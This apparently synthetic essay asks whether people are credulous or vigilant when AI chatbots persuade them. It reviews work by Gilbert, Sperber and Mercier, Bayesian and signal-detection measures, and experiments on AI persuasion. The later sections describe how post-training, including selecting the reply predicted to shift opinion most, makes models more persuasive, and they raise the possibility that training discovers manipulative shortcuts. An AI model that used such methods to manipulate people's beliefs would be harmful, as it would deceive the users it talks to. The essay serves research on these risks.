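# Are people credulous or vigilant when an AI system tries to persuade them?

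## What the credulity and vigilance accounts claim

A conversational AI system exchanges written or spoken messages with a person using a large language model, which is software that has learned the patterns of human writing from very large amounts of text. In controlled experiments, a short conversation with such a system changes what people say they believe, often by more than a conversation with a human persuader does. Philosophers and psychologists were debating why people believe what others tell them long before these systems existed, and the two main positions in that debate lead to quite different interpretations of the experiments.

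Suppose a woman rates her confidence that a proposed bypass will cut traffic in her town at 70 out of 100. She then talks with a chatbot for six minutes. It describes other towns where new roads filled up within a few years and explains why that tends to happen. Afterwards she rates her confidence at 55. The same drop could have happened in two ways. She may have accepted the replies without asking whether those towns exist or whether the explanation holds. Or she may have compared the explanation with what she remembers of the last road the county built, considered whether a chatbot is likely to know about traffic, and found nothing wrong.

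Credulity is a tendency to accept what other people say without adequately checking the message or its source. Epistemic vigilance, or vigilance, is the set of mental checks people use to decide how much to believe what others tell them. If credulity explains the woman's answer, anyone who can show her fluent text can persuade her, regardless of the text's quality, but if vigilance explains it, a persuader has to give her something that passes her checks.

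### Belief as the starting point

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, trace the credulity account to the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1764 that God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to accept what others say. Reid called the second disposition the Principle of Credulity and viewed it favorably. The experimental version of the account, which comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, presents credulity less favorably.

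*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) compares two seventeenth-century accounts of belief. Descartes thought the mind first holds an idea without judging it, then judges it true or false. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already means accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. The paper compares the mind to a library. Descartes's librarian puts a blue tag on every work of fact and a red tag on every work of fiction, so a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction. This saves a great deal of work if most of the books are factual, but an unread novel looks the same as a work of fact. Both librarians sort the books correctly if they are allowed to finish, so finding out which one resembles the mind requires interrupting the process.

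Thirty-five students learned what they thought were Hopi words from sentences on a screen, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The word *true* or *false* followed most sentences. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students took a memory test. The interruption did not reduce memory for true sentences (58 per cent correct with the tone, 55 per cent without), but it cut correct answers on false sentences from 55 to 35 per cent. Students misremembered a third of the interrupted false sentences as true, but only 17 per cent of the interrupted true ones as false. They were not simply guessing "true" when unsure, because they labelled sentences they had never seen "false" more often than "true".

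A second experiment replaced the sentences with photographs of smiling men, whose happiness the experimenters labelled genuine or fake. Interruption again had no effect on accuracy for genuine smiles but lowered it for fake ones, from 65 to 35 per cent. The result was the same whether the label came before or after the face. Because even advance warning did not help, Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that people cannot simply decide to be sceptical for a while. The samples were small (20 students for the faces), and the statistical support is modest. If there were no real effect, a pattern as strong as the one for the Hopi words would still appear about three times in a hundred.

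In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) came closer to studying persuasion than the work with nonsense words did, by giving people false information about a criminal defendant. According to *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018), participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Half the participants also had to search for a digit while they read, which was meant to use up their attention (psychologists call this cognitive load). Everyone then proposed a prison term. The website Read the Sequences reports that undistracted readers gave 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 when they made it look milder. Distracted readers gave nearly twice as long for the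 crime made to look worse as for the one made to look milder, which got 5.83 years. The false statements influenced their prison terms even though the text marked those statements as false.

Timothy Levine, who studies communication and deception, also argues that people believe by default. According to his truth-default theory, people presume honesty without thinking about it, and consider deception only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a contradiction with known facts. In his view this presumption usually serves people well, because most people tell the truth most of the time, but it leaves them open to competent liars, who give them no prompt. Sperber and his co-authors, who reject the credulity account, agree that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even when the speaker is three years old, and that training helps little. Levine's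 theory describes an expectation about people, whereas Gilbert's describes how the mind stores any sentence it understands, and so applies to every speaker, human or not.

The effect of repetition also supports the credulity account. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, cites experiments in which exposure to a claim made it more believable simply because it had become familiar. Familiarity is a poor reason to believe a claim when people may have heard it from only one speaker.

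### Replies to Gilbert

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing about what a twyrin is. In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that Gilbert got his result because his statements were uninformative when false. They showed 20 students photographs of faces, each with a statement about the person marked true or false, and interrupted some of the trials with a tone. Some statements were informative when false. For example, learning that someone does *not* own a television shows that the person is unusual. Others, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", gave the students almost no information when false. Gilbert's pattern reappeared for the uninformative statements but not for the informative ones, for which students remembered interrupted false statements as accurately as interrupted true ones.

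Their second experiment tested belief more directly. Sixteen students read a statement, for instance that a person thinks things turn out for the best, and then decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised *optimist* and words like it in 626 milliseconds on average when the statement was labelled true, 721 when it was labelled false, and 698 when they did not yet know which it was. If understanding a statement already meant believing it, response times for the unlabelled statements should have been close to those for the true ones, but they were closer to those for the false ones. People can apparently understand a claim without yet accepting or rejecting it, much as Descartes supposed.

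Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) added that prior knowledge also matters. When readers knew enough about a subject to recognise a false statement, interrupting them no longer made them more likely to believe it, which suggests that they had rejected it more or less as they read it. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. Their conference poster, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, reports Gilbert's pattern for plausible claims but the reverse for implausible ones, where students mistook more truths for falsehoods. That reversal could not occur if people stored every claim as true by default, but it could if they fall back on what seems likely.

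Pantazi and her colleagues fault these critics for using lists of unrelated statements, which are unlike almost anything people hear in ordinary life. They went back to the crime reports and played them to 74 students in Brussels. One voice read the true statements and another read the false ones, and the students knew which was which. Half of the students also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*. The students judged an offender more harshly when the false statements made him look worse, by about half a standard deviation, and the counting task made no difference (0.48 standard deviations with it, 0.57 without). In a later experiment, the effect was smaller when similar material was presented as a list.

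This result is a problem for both accounts. Gilbert's mechanism implies that distraction should matter, and it did not. The vigilance account is also in difficulty, because attentive listeners who knew exactly which voice to ignore still failed to ignore it. A likely explanation is that a connected story builds a picture of a person, and nobody can cleanly remove the false parts afterwards. A conversation with a chatbot is much more like a connected story than a list, so this result is more relevant to the woman and her bypass than the Hopi words are.

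Sperber and his co-authors also object that default belief can't explain how people know when to be critical. Its defenders allow that people become critical when circumstances call for it, but recognising those circumstances seems to require that people were already monitoring what they hear. The objection applies to both Gilbert's second step and Levine's prompts, since a contradiction can only prompt a listener who notices it.

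### Why vigilance should exist at all

The vigilance account starts with an evolutionary argument. People get most of what they know from others. Other people are wrong about as often as the listener is and know things the listener does not, so if competence were the only concern, even blind reliance on them might be beneficial. But speakers also have their own interests. They talk to produce some effect in the listener, and do best to choose whatever message will produce it, true or false. If listeners believed everything, speakers with different interests would exploit them, the losses would cancel what listeners gain from listening, and listeners would do better to stop. Speakers would then have no reason to talk. Since people talk all the time, Sperber and his co-authors infer that listeners must adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average, and that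 the ability to do so must have evolved together with the ability to communicate.

I think the argument establishes less than it may seem to.

The evolutionary argument rules out wholesale gullibility, but because it holds only "on average", it allows for many mistakes. In Levine's rival account, most speakers are honest for reasons other than listeners' vigilance, such as fear for their reputation, so believing them by default also benefits listeners. Sperber and colleagues answer that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, since there is little point in telling a lie that the audience will catch. Any selection that occurred was among human speakers, and Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, concedes that checks which evolved in older conditions might lag behind new kinds of persuasion.

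Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust and rules out only blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without fear of collision because everyone pays slight attention to other people's paths, mostly without noticing, and closer attention when somebody lurches.

### The three checks

Plausibility checking compares a claim with what the listener already believes. It takes little effort, because a listener has to recall some relevant beliefs just to understand the sentence, and a clash with those beliefs shows up in the process. The result of a clash depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker and how confident he is in his own belief. If a drunk in the street announces a white elephant around the corner, the listener keeps his beliefs and dismisses the drunk. If a man who looks about 22 says that he is 29, the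 listener drops his guess, since the man should know his own age. When the listener has confidence in both the speaker and his own belief, he has to stop and think. The check doesn't help a listener who knows nothing about a subject, because he has no beliefs that a falsehood would contradict.

The second check concerns the source. A reliable speaker must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they want to share it. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who can be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. People also rely on much cruder impressions. In one experiment, people judged the trustworthiness of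 faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their judgments correlated at 0.73 with those of other viewers who had no time limit.

Attention to a speaker's motives has a name of its own, motivational vigilance. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, define it as tracking the intentions and incentives that may bias what a speaker says. They use a mathematical model from the psychologist Kerem Oktar and others, in which a speaker chooses words according to a joint reward:

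joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

Here λ, which runs from 0 to 1, stands for the speaker's benevolence, and both rewards depend on what the listener does. The speaker favours statements that would lead a listener who takes them at face value to act in ways that produce a high joint reward. A vigilant listener reasons backwards from what the speaker says, taking these motives into account. Suppose a broker with λ near 0 earns $1,000 if a client buys a certain fund. He would recommend the fund even if it was bad, so the client learns almost nothing about it from his recommendation. The same recommendation from a close friend who earns nothing from the sale would be good evidence that the fund is worth buying.

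People do behave somewhat like this. In an earlier experiment that Wu and colleagues adapted for language models, pairs of players estimated numbers of coloured dots. One player saw either the other's deliberate advice or the other's real answer, obtained by spying. Players moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent of the way towards a spied answer, a small difference in the expected direction. Wu and colleagues add that a skilled manipulator can get around motivational vigilance by building a relationship with the target or doing them a favour first.

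The last check, evaluating arguments, works even when the listener doesn't trust the speaker. Suppose Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend. Andy might not believe Barbara if she simply insisted that Steve has one, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately, and Andy can draw the conclusion himself. Sperber and colleagues hold that human reasoning evolved for exchanges of this kind, so that speakers could find arguments and listeners could test them. They cite confirmation bias, people's habit of looking for reasons that support their own side, which makes much more sense in a tool for convincing others than in one for private truth-seeking. An argument can therefore persuade someone who hasn't decided whether to trust the speaker. But arguments still need premises, and Andy may have to take Barbara's word for the visits to New York.

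### Mercier's evidence, and doubts about it

Mercier argues that these checks hold up outside the laboratory and that people are not strongly gullible. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers fail. According to UnHerd, he also argues in the book that Nazi propaganda and Hitler's speeches did not win over most Germans. The best quantitative evidence comes from political campaigns. Jones and Bergen cite two studies of campaign effects in support of this view. In one of them, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on American general elections and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was about zero.

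Many people do believe false things. Mercier argues that most of these falsehoods pass people's plausibility checks because they fit what people already thought. People are also less careful about beliefs they will never have to act on. UnHerd gives the example of flat-earthers, who keep their belief apart from the rest of their lives. Advertising, too, can be profitable without much persuasion. If two brands of toothpaste are practically identical, a shopper loses nothing by choosing the one with the more appealing advertisement, and the company gains a sale.

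The toothpaste example can also support the credulity account. The *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the blog *Traditions of Conflict* objects that a habit of responding to small cues may usually be harmless but gives manipulators an opening. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer takes up a harder case in Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*. He asks how people with working vigilance end up in a closed community of believers that does not welcome dissent. Two of the answers he takes from standard psychology would fit the credulity account. One is that people's mental equipment is poor to begin with, and the other is that it misfires when they are not paying attention.

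The weak effects of campaigns show that people are hard to persuade by such means, but not why. A leaflet may change nobody's vote because its readers were vigilant, but also because they threw it away unread or because an opposing leaflet cancelled its effect. A leaflet also gives its reader no chance to raise an objection and get a reply, as the woman with the bypass could. The vigilance account itself implies that a persuader who can reply should succeed more often than a leaflet. The failure of mass persuasion is therefore weak evidence about conversation, and a large effect of conversation would not by itself refute Mercier.

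The two accounts are closer than their slogans suggest. Gilbert never denied that people reject claims on reflection, and Sperber and colleagues allow that understanding may carry some bias towards acceptance, which would be reasonable where most speakers are honest. They disagree about how much people check claims, how early the checking starts and how easily it fails. Both accounts can be right about different situations. Someone half-listening to a claim about a sport she does not follow has no reason to check it and may well remember it as true, but she may examine every sentence of an argument against her plan for her savings.

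### The dispute applied to AI

Jones and Bergen applied this debate to persuasion by AI. They distinguish rational persuasion, which works openly through reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Deception is manipulation by means of false beliefs. They admit that the distinction is unclear, since mentioning only the facts that help one's case could count as either persuasion or manipulation. The distinction describes the persuader's method, whereas credulity and vigilance describe how the listener judges a message. These do not always correspond, because a careful listener can believe a well-made lie and a careless one can accept a sound argument merely because it was long.

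Jones and Bergen consider two possibilities. If superficial shortcuts can persuade people whatever the content is worth, then language models are well placed to exploit them. Developers can reward a model directly for changing minds, and this training could discover shortcuts that no human persuader has found. Jones and Bergen write that the result could alter people's beliefs rapidly and radically. If people instead change their minds for basically good reasons, and the exceptions are rare or confined to beliefs of little practical importance, then a more polished argument gains little, and might even help the truth spread by making people think. Neither possibility quite covers miscalibrated vigilance, in which people check what they are told but rely on cues that no longer track reliability. Jones and Bergen also point out that language models make the question easier to study, because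 an experimenter can instruct a model to argue the same case once by emotional appeal and once by reasoning alone, then compare how far each version moves people.

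## How to tell credulity from vigilance in a persuasion experiment

After her conversation with the chatbot, the woman lowered her confidence in the bypass from 70 to 55. A careful listener should also change her mind, sometimes a lot, when a reliable speaker gives her good evidence, so a larger drop would not have been a clearer sign of credulity. Probability theory gives a standard for how much her confidence should change.

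### How far a careful listener should move

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × (probability of hearing this if the claim is true ÷ probability of hearing this if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. The prior is a person's belief before they see the evidence, and the posterior is their belief afterwards.

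The woman began 70 per cent confident that the bypass would cut traffic, so her prior that it would not was 0.30. Suppose the chatbot says the bypass will not cut traffic, and that it would say this with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 9, so her odds that the claim is true rise from 0.43 to 3.86, a probability of about 0.79. Her confidence that the bypass will cut traffic should therefore fall from 70 to 21 per cent. This drop is more than three times the one she reported, and it involves no credulity.

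Now suppose that a group opposed to the road set up the chatbot to argue against the bypass whatever the facts. It would make the same assertion whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her belief should stay at 0.30. If she doesn't know this and assumes the chatbot is honest, she will still move to 0.79. Her reasoning is correct but her estimate of the speaker is wrong, which is the simplest form of miscalibrated vigilance. An experimenter could not detect the mistake from her ratings alone.

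Most people would be unsure which kind of chatbot they had. If she thinks the two kinds are equally likely, the ratio falls to about 1.7 and her belief should rise only to 0.43. Even if the honest kind never made a mistake, the ratio would be 2 and her belief should rise only to 0.46. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) conclude more generally in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that a partly reliable source can move a listener only so far, however strong its evidence. The source's reliability multiplies the effect of the message, so good evidence changes a listener's belief less when she doubts the source.

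A message can also change what the listener thinks of the speaker. In a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose the woman thinks the source is equally likely to be either, and that a random answer is like a coin toss. When she hears that the bypass will fail, her belief in the claim rises from 0.30 to 0.56, but her trust in the source drops from 0.50 to 0.38 because it told her something she found unlikely. If her belief had started at 0.70, the same message would have raised her trust to 0.58. A speaker can therefore gain trust just by saying what people already think is likely.

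Bayes' theorem is a standard of good reasoning, and people often fall short of it when they have to do the arithmetic. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, cite a study in which 95 of 100 doctors interpreted a positive test as if the rarity of the disease made no difference. People do better when they judge ordinary arguments. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students in South Wales how convinced a character should be that a drug was safe after hearing about the evidence from a friend. The friend cited either one experiment or fifty, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students gave weight to both the evidence and the source, and strong evidence counted for more when the source was good, as Bayes' theorem implies.

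### Why anyone should listen to a persuader

The chatbot with a likelihood ratio of 1 raises a wider puzzle, which Little (2023) states as a theorem in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*. If a listener understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' theorem, her posterior, averaged over all the messages she might hear, must equal her prior. If she expected a conversation to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already.

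For example, given her prior of 0.30, she should expect a 34% chance that the honest chatbot says the bypass will fail, which would raise her belief to 0.79, and a 66% chance that it denies this, which would lower her belief to about 0.05. The average, weighted by these chances, is exactly 0.30. Little also shows that a speaker who always wants the same response, and can say anything without penalty, cannot persuade her. If one message persuaded her, the speaker would send it every time, and it would stop carrying information.

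Real speakers do persuade, and Little describes five ways the assumptions can fail. A message may be easier to send for someone with a good case. Speaker and listener may want some of the same things. The listener may be able to verify what she hears, or the speaker may care about a reputation for honesty or competence. The speaker may also commit in advance to not lying too often. Reputation is a weaker safeguard with a language model because, as Jones and Bergen point out, models do not face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from deceiving. Much therefore depends on whether people can verify the reasons a model gives.

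When a chatbot has been instructed to oppose the bypass, its bare assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1, but a real town it describes can still be good evidence. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, developed the Bayesian theory of argument strength to explain why some arguments are much stronger than others of the same form. For example, it is reasonable to conclude that a drug is safe because fifty studies found no side effects, since a harmful drug would probably have shown some by then, but it is absurd to conclude that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

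Little's theorem allows careful people's beliefs to shift on average in an experiment. The theorem's average covers everything the listener thought she might hear, whereas an experimenter chooses particular claims, some true and some false. With the honest chatbot, the woman's average posterior would be 0.72 if the bypass was going to fail and 0.12 if it was not. Careful listeners with a reliable adviser therefore move towards the truth. If people move equally far towards whatever the persuader argues, they may not be checking, they may have the wrong idea of the persuader, or the messages may have given them no way to tell true claims from false ones.

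### Willingness to accept and ability to discriminate

Someone who accepts most of what a chatbot tells her may do so because she accepts nearly everything, or because most of it looks true to her. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates these. It uses two percentages: how many true claims a person accepts, and how many false ones. The function z converts each percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 40 per cent becomes −0.25. Then:

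sensitivity: d′ = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

Sensitivity measures how well a person tells true claims from false ones, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The criterion measures how much convincing a person needs. It is negative for someone who leans towards accepting claims and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting them.

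Suppose Ann accepts 80 per cent of a chatbot's true claims and 40 per cent of its false ones. Her d′ is about 1.10 and her c is −0.29. Ben also accepts 80 per cent of the true claims, but he accepts 75 per cent of the false ones, so his d′ is about 0.17 and his c is −0.76. An experiment that used only true claims would find no difference between Ann and Ben. Carol accepts 60 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones. She looks much more sceptical than Ann, but her d′ is the same because she applies a stricter standard to all claims, whether true or false. A warning that made Ann respond like Carol would lead her to believe fewer falsehoods but also fewer truths, and she would be no better at telling them apart.

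*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds myside bias, a tendency to accept claims more readily when they fit one's own views. This bias can make people look credulous when an experiment's claims suit them and stubborn when they don't.

Neither a person's bar for accepting claims nor their sensitivity measures credulity by itself. If nine in ten of the claims a person meets are true, a low bar is sensible. Sensitivity depends on the messages as well as the listener. A participant may check every claim and still score near zero if the false ones come with invented evidence that nobody could distinguish from real evidence in six minutes. Low sensitivity shows that people either checked and failed or didn't check at all. To find out which, an experimenter has to vary the things people might be checking.

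### Seven tests

In each test below, the experimenter changes one feature of the conversation and tries to keep the rest the same. The table shows pure cases, but a real group of people may well show a mixture.

| What changes | Credulity | Working vigilance | Miscalibrated vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument quality | Sound, weak and missing reasons have similar effects | Sound reasons move belief much further | Length, figures and detail move belief, even when the reasons are empty or invented |
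| Truth of the claim | True and false claims gain equally | There is a large truth advantage | The truth advantage shrinks or disappears when the false case looks equally well supported |
| Prior knowledge | Knowledge makes little difference | People who know more resist false claims better | Knowledge protects people only from errors they can recognise |
| Track record | People go on relying on an adviser that keeps being wrong | Reliance falls with errors and recovers with accuracy | Reliance follows apparent competence until ground-truth feedback corrects it |
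| Manner of speech | People accept claims in any manner | Confidence and warmth matter only as far as they track reliability | Confidence and warmth raise acceptance even when they do not track reliability |
| Known identity and motive | Disclosure changes little | People discount speakers who have reason to mislead | People react to the label rather than to actual reliability, and miss hidden motives |
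| Stakes and time | Hurry and distraction raise acceptance | Higher stakes and more time improve discrimination | People check harder but discriminate little better |

Some of these tests separate only two of the accounts. Better arguments usually look better too, so both working and miscalibrated vigilance imply that they will persuade more people. To separate those two, an experimenter has to vary an argument's quality and its appearance separately, for instance by replacing true statistics with false ones while keeping the message's length, tone and number of statistics the same. Giving people more time to think is a poor test of credulity against working vigilance, because Gilbert also held that people reject false claims when they can think about them.

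Varying several features of a message at once can show whether the effect of one depends on another. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen gave professionals workplace emails that differed in the sender's reliability and the strength of the argument. Half the participants saw the words "Edited by ChatGPT" in the sign-off. People had written all the emails, so the label was the only difference between the two groups. This design can show whether the label only lowers belief in all the emails equally or also changes how much weight readers give to the sender's reliability and the strength of the argument.

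### How the design can mislead

The meaning of an effect depends on the comparison group. Little defines persuasion by comparison with a listener who receives no new information. Suppose belief in a claim rises from 40 to 52 after a conversation with an AI, and from 40 to 43 in people who chat with it about something unrelated. The persuasion effect is 9 points, because the other 3 came from being in a study, talking to a chatbot or answering the same question twice. Without a control group, the experimenter would have attributed all 12 points to the arguments.

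A control conversation does not show why belief rose by the other 9 points, so a third group could read a single sentence asserting the claim. If their belief rises from 40 to 49, the bare assertion accounts for 6 of the 9 points, and the reasons and the exchange added only 3. That result could reflect either credulity or justified trust, because an assertion from a reliable adviser can have a likelihood ratio of 9. To tell these apart, the experimenter would also have to attribute the sentence to a speaker whom people consider unreliable and see whether the 6 points disappear.

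Many experiments test whether an AI or a human is more persuasive. But an AI can write more text and draw on more facts in the same time, so it may be more persuasive because it gives people more evidence. Labeling the same text as written by a person or by an AI isolates the effect of the speaker's identity, but it excludes the effects of anything the AI does differently.

Experiments that test whether true claims persuade people more than false ones have a similar weakness. If a model argues badly when told to defend a falsehood, the true side will win even among people who judge only how polished the text is, so its advantage would come from the model's arguments rather than people's vigilance. To control for this, the experimenter could have independent judges rate the arguments for quality without knowing which side is true, then compare only arguments with similar ratings.

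How far a belief moves also depends on where it starts. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a belief of 30% by 49 points, but raises a belief of 90% by only 9. Hahn and colleagues likewise note that stronger evidence produces more change in the middle of the scale and less near its ends. If people already half-believe the true claims and doubt the false ones, the false claims may gain more points even when people respond to evidence perfectly. Researchers can avoid this by choosing claims with similar starting beliefs, or by measuring change in odds, provided that people use the scale as a probability. Under Bayes' theorem, no amount of evidence can move people who answer 0 or 100. Karabelnicoff and Madsen removed eight such participants, which makes sense for testing a Bayesian model but also excludes some of the most stubborn people.

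Participants may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants. If everyone adds 5 points in the direction the chatbot argued, true and false claims will both seem more persuasive than they are, which is the pattern credulity would produce. Hahn and colleagues reduced this risk by showing each student only one version of the argument on any topic, so the students could not see what was changing. They also distinguish what people think *should* convince someone from what convinces them personally. Their question about Jimmy measures what should convince someone, so in a second experiment they asked students for their own belief in an energy drink before and after reading about it. Karabelnicoff and Madsen asked whether one employee would follow another's advice, which is an even less direct measure of what the reader believes.

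Paying people for accurate answers gives them a reason not to agree just to be polite. But the experiment then tests whether people *can* check a claim when it is worth their while, rather than whether they usually do, and much of what they read from a chatbot may not seem worth checking. An experiment without payment may be closer to idle reading, and running both versions would measure the effect of payment.

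Finally, d′ has no meaning for questions with no known answer. An experimenter can score beliefs about the boiling point of a liquid, but not beliefs about whether taxes are too high. Experiments on political opinions can still vary the quality of the arguments or check the accuracy of individual facts, though a selection of accurate facts may be one-sided. Quiz questions have known answers, but people may care so little about the answers that they have no reason to resist persuasion.

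### Can miscalibrated vigilance explain anything?

The claim that people are vigilant may be empty, because it can so easily explain both outcomes. If people resist a false claim, one can say their vigilance worked, and if they accept it, one can say some cue misled them. The woman's move from 0.30 to 0.45 implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so one could always say that she judged the chatbot's message to be evidence of that strength. If she had moved to 0.79, one could say the same with a ratio of about 9.

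Bowers and Davis complain that researchers can adjust the priors and likelihoods in Bayesian theories of the mind until almost any behaviour looks optimal. In the cases they review, researchers often did so after seeing the data. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, reply that Bowers and Davis did not compare the framework with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis (2012) respond that different priors and likelihoods would probably fit the same data just as well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one set.

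Explanations in terms of reasonable updating are very flexible. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes models in which two people see the same evidence, both update rationally, and end up further apart because they began with different background assumptions. If even that can count as rational, such explanations need some outside constraint.

One constraint is to measure, before the main experiment, what people take as a sign of reliability. Karabelnicoff and Madsen had 70 people rate the senders and arguments in a pilot study and used the averages to set the values in their model, so they could not choose values to fit the main results. The same method would work for confidence or detail in a chatbot's replies. If a pilot group treats detailed figures as a mark of competence, removing the figures should weaken persuasion by a predictable amount. If removing them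 makes no difference, miscalibration through that cue does not explain the persuasion. Proposing a new cue after each failure would make the account untestable, as its critics suspect it is.

In a stronger test, the experimenter corrects participants' estimate of the chatbot by telling them that it will argue for the claim whether or not it is true, and checks that they understand and believe this. Participants then read an assertion with no reasons attached, because reasons can be good evidence even from a biased source. By their own estimate, the chatbot is as likely to make the assertion if it is false as if it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1), so vigilant people should barely change their beliefs. If participants change their beliefs as much as people who think the chatbot is honest, they are not using their estimate of the chatbot, and credulity is the better explanation. This outcome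 is plausible, because students in a study by Pantazi and her colleagues were influenced by statements from a voice they knew was lying.

If people are vigilant, their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness should also predict how much each of them changes their mind. The experimenter has to ask for these ratings before the conversation, because people who have just changed their minds may decide afterwards that the chatbot must have been trustworthy. If people can still tell true claims from false ones when both are equally confident, fluent and detailed, this would support the idea that their vigilance works, because miscalibrated listeners would have lost the cues they depend on.

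## Whether people respond to an AI's reasons or to their quantity

If people simply believed what a chatbot told them, it would be almost as persuasive without giving reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this on people who believed conspiracy theories. Earlier experiments had shown that a conversation with an AI can weaken such beliefs, and this study examined which part of the conversation does so.

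### Removing the facts

In the first of two experiments, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model condensed each answer into one statement, and the participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Everyone in the analysis began at 50 or above. They then discussed the theory with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which argued against it, and rated the statement again.

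With its ordinary instructions, the model lowered average confidence from 80.5 to 69.6, a fall of 10.9 points. For another group, the researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. It still said the theory was false, but filled its messages with analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking participants to think about the victims of 9/11. This group's confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

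*Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint, described this as a null effect in its abstract. In the 2026 version, the fall is small but statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of it may have nothing to do with persuasion, because in the second experiment, people who talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their ratings, by 1.4 points.

When the AI only asserted that a theory was false, even with stories and sympathy added, it had about a third of the effect of the full argument. Removing the sympathy but keeping the argument made no detectable difference. When the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them, it did much less to build rapport, yet confidence in the theory still fell by 11.6 points. Costello and colleagues also cite an election study by Lin and others (2025), in which AI canvassers in Canada and Poland became far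 less persuasive when they could not use factual claims.

These results count against the simplest form of credulity, in which sound, weak and missing reasons all work equally well. They are weaker evidence that people check the reasons they get. For example, the model claimed that, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, some steel had reached up to 1,000°C. Few participants could have verified that during the conversation. Someone could take the figure on trust, reason correctly from it and give up the theory, much as Andy had to take Barbara's word for Steve's visits to New York. That person would be credulous about the premise but would still respond to the argument.

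The instruction also removed specific facts, named sources and precise wording all at once, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment therefore shows that the three matter in combination, but not which of them made the difference.

### More claims, more persuasion

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI varied how much evidence the models gave. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 0–100 scale, talked with one of 19 language models that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The 707 statements were politically balanced, and the models ranged from ones small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in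 early 2025. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

The researchers tested which "levers" make a model more persuasive. One was its size, measured by the computation used in its initial training. Ten times more computation added about 1.6 points. Post-training, which adjusts a model after that initial training, could add more. In one method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for models that otherwise shifted opinion by 7.3 points. Across the methods tested, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent.

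Developers can produce such gains without aiming at persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months apart according to the UK AI Security Institute, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. They were the same size, and the difference is larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computation.

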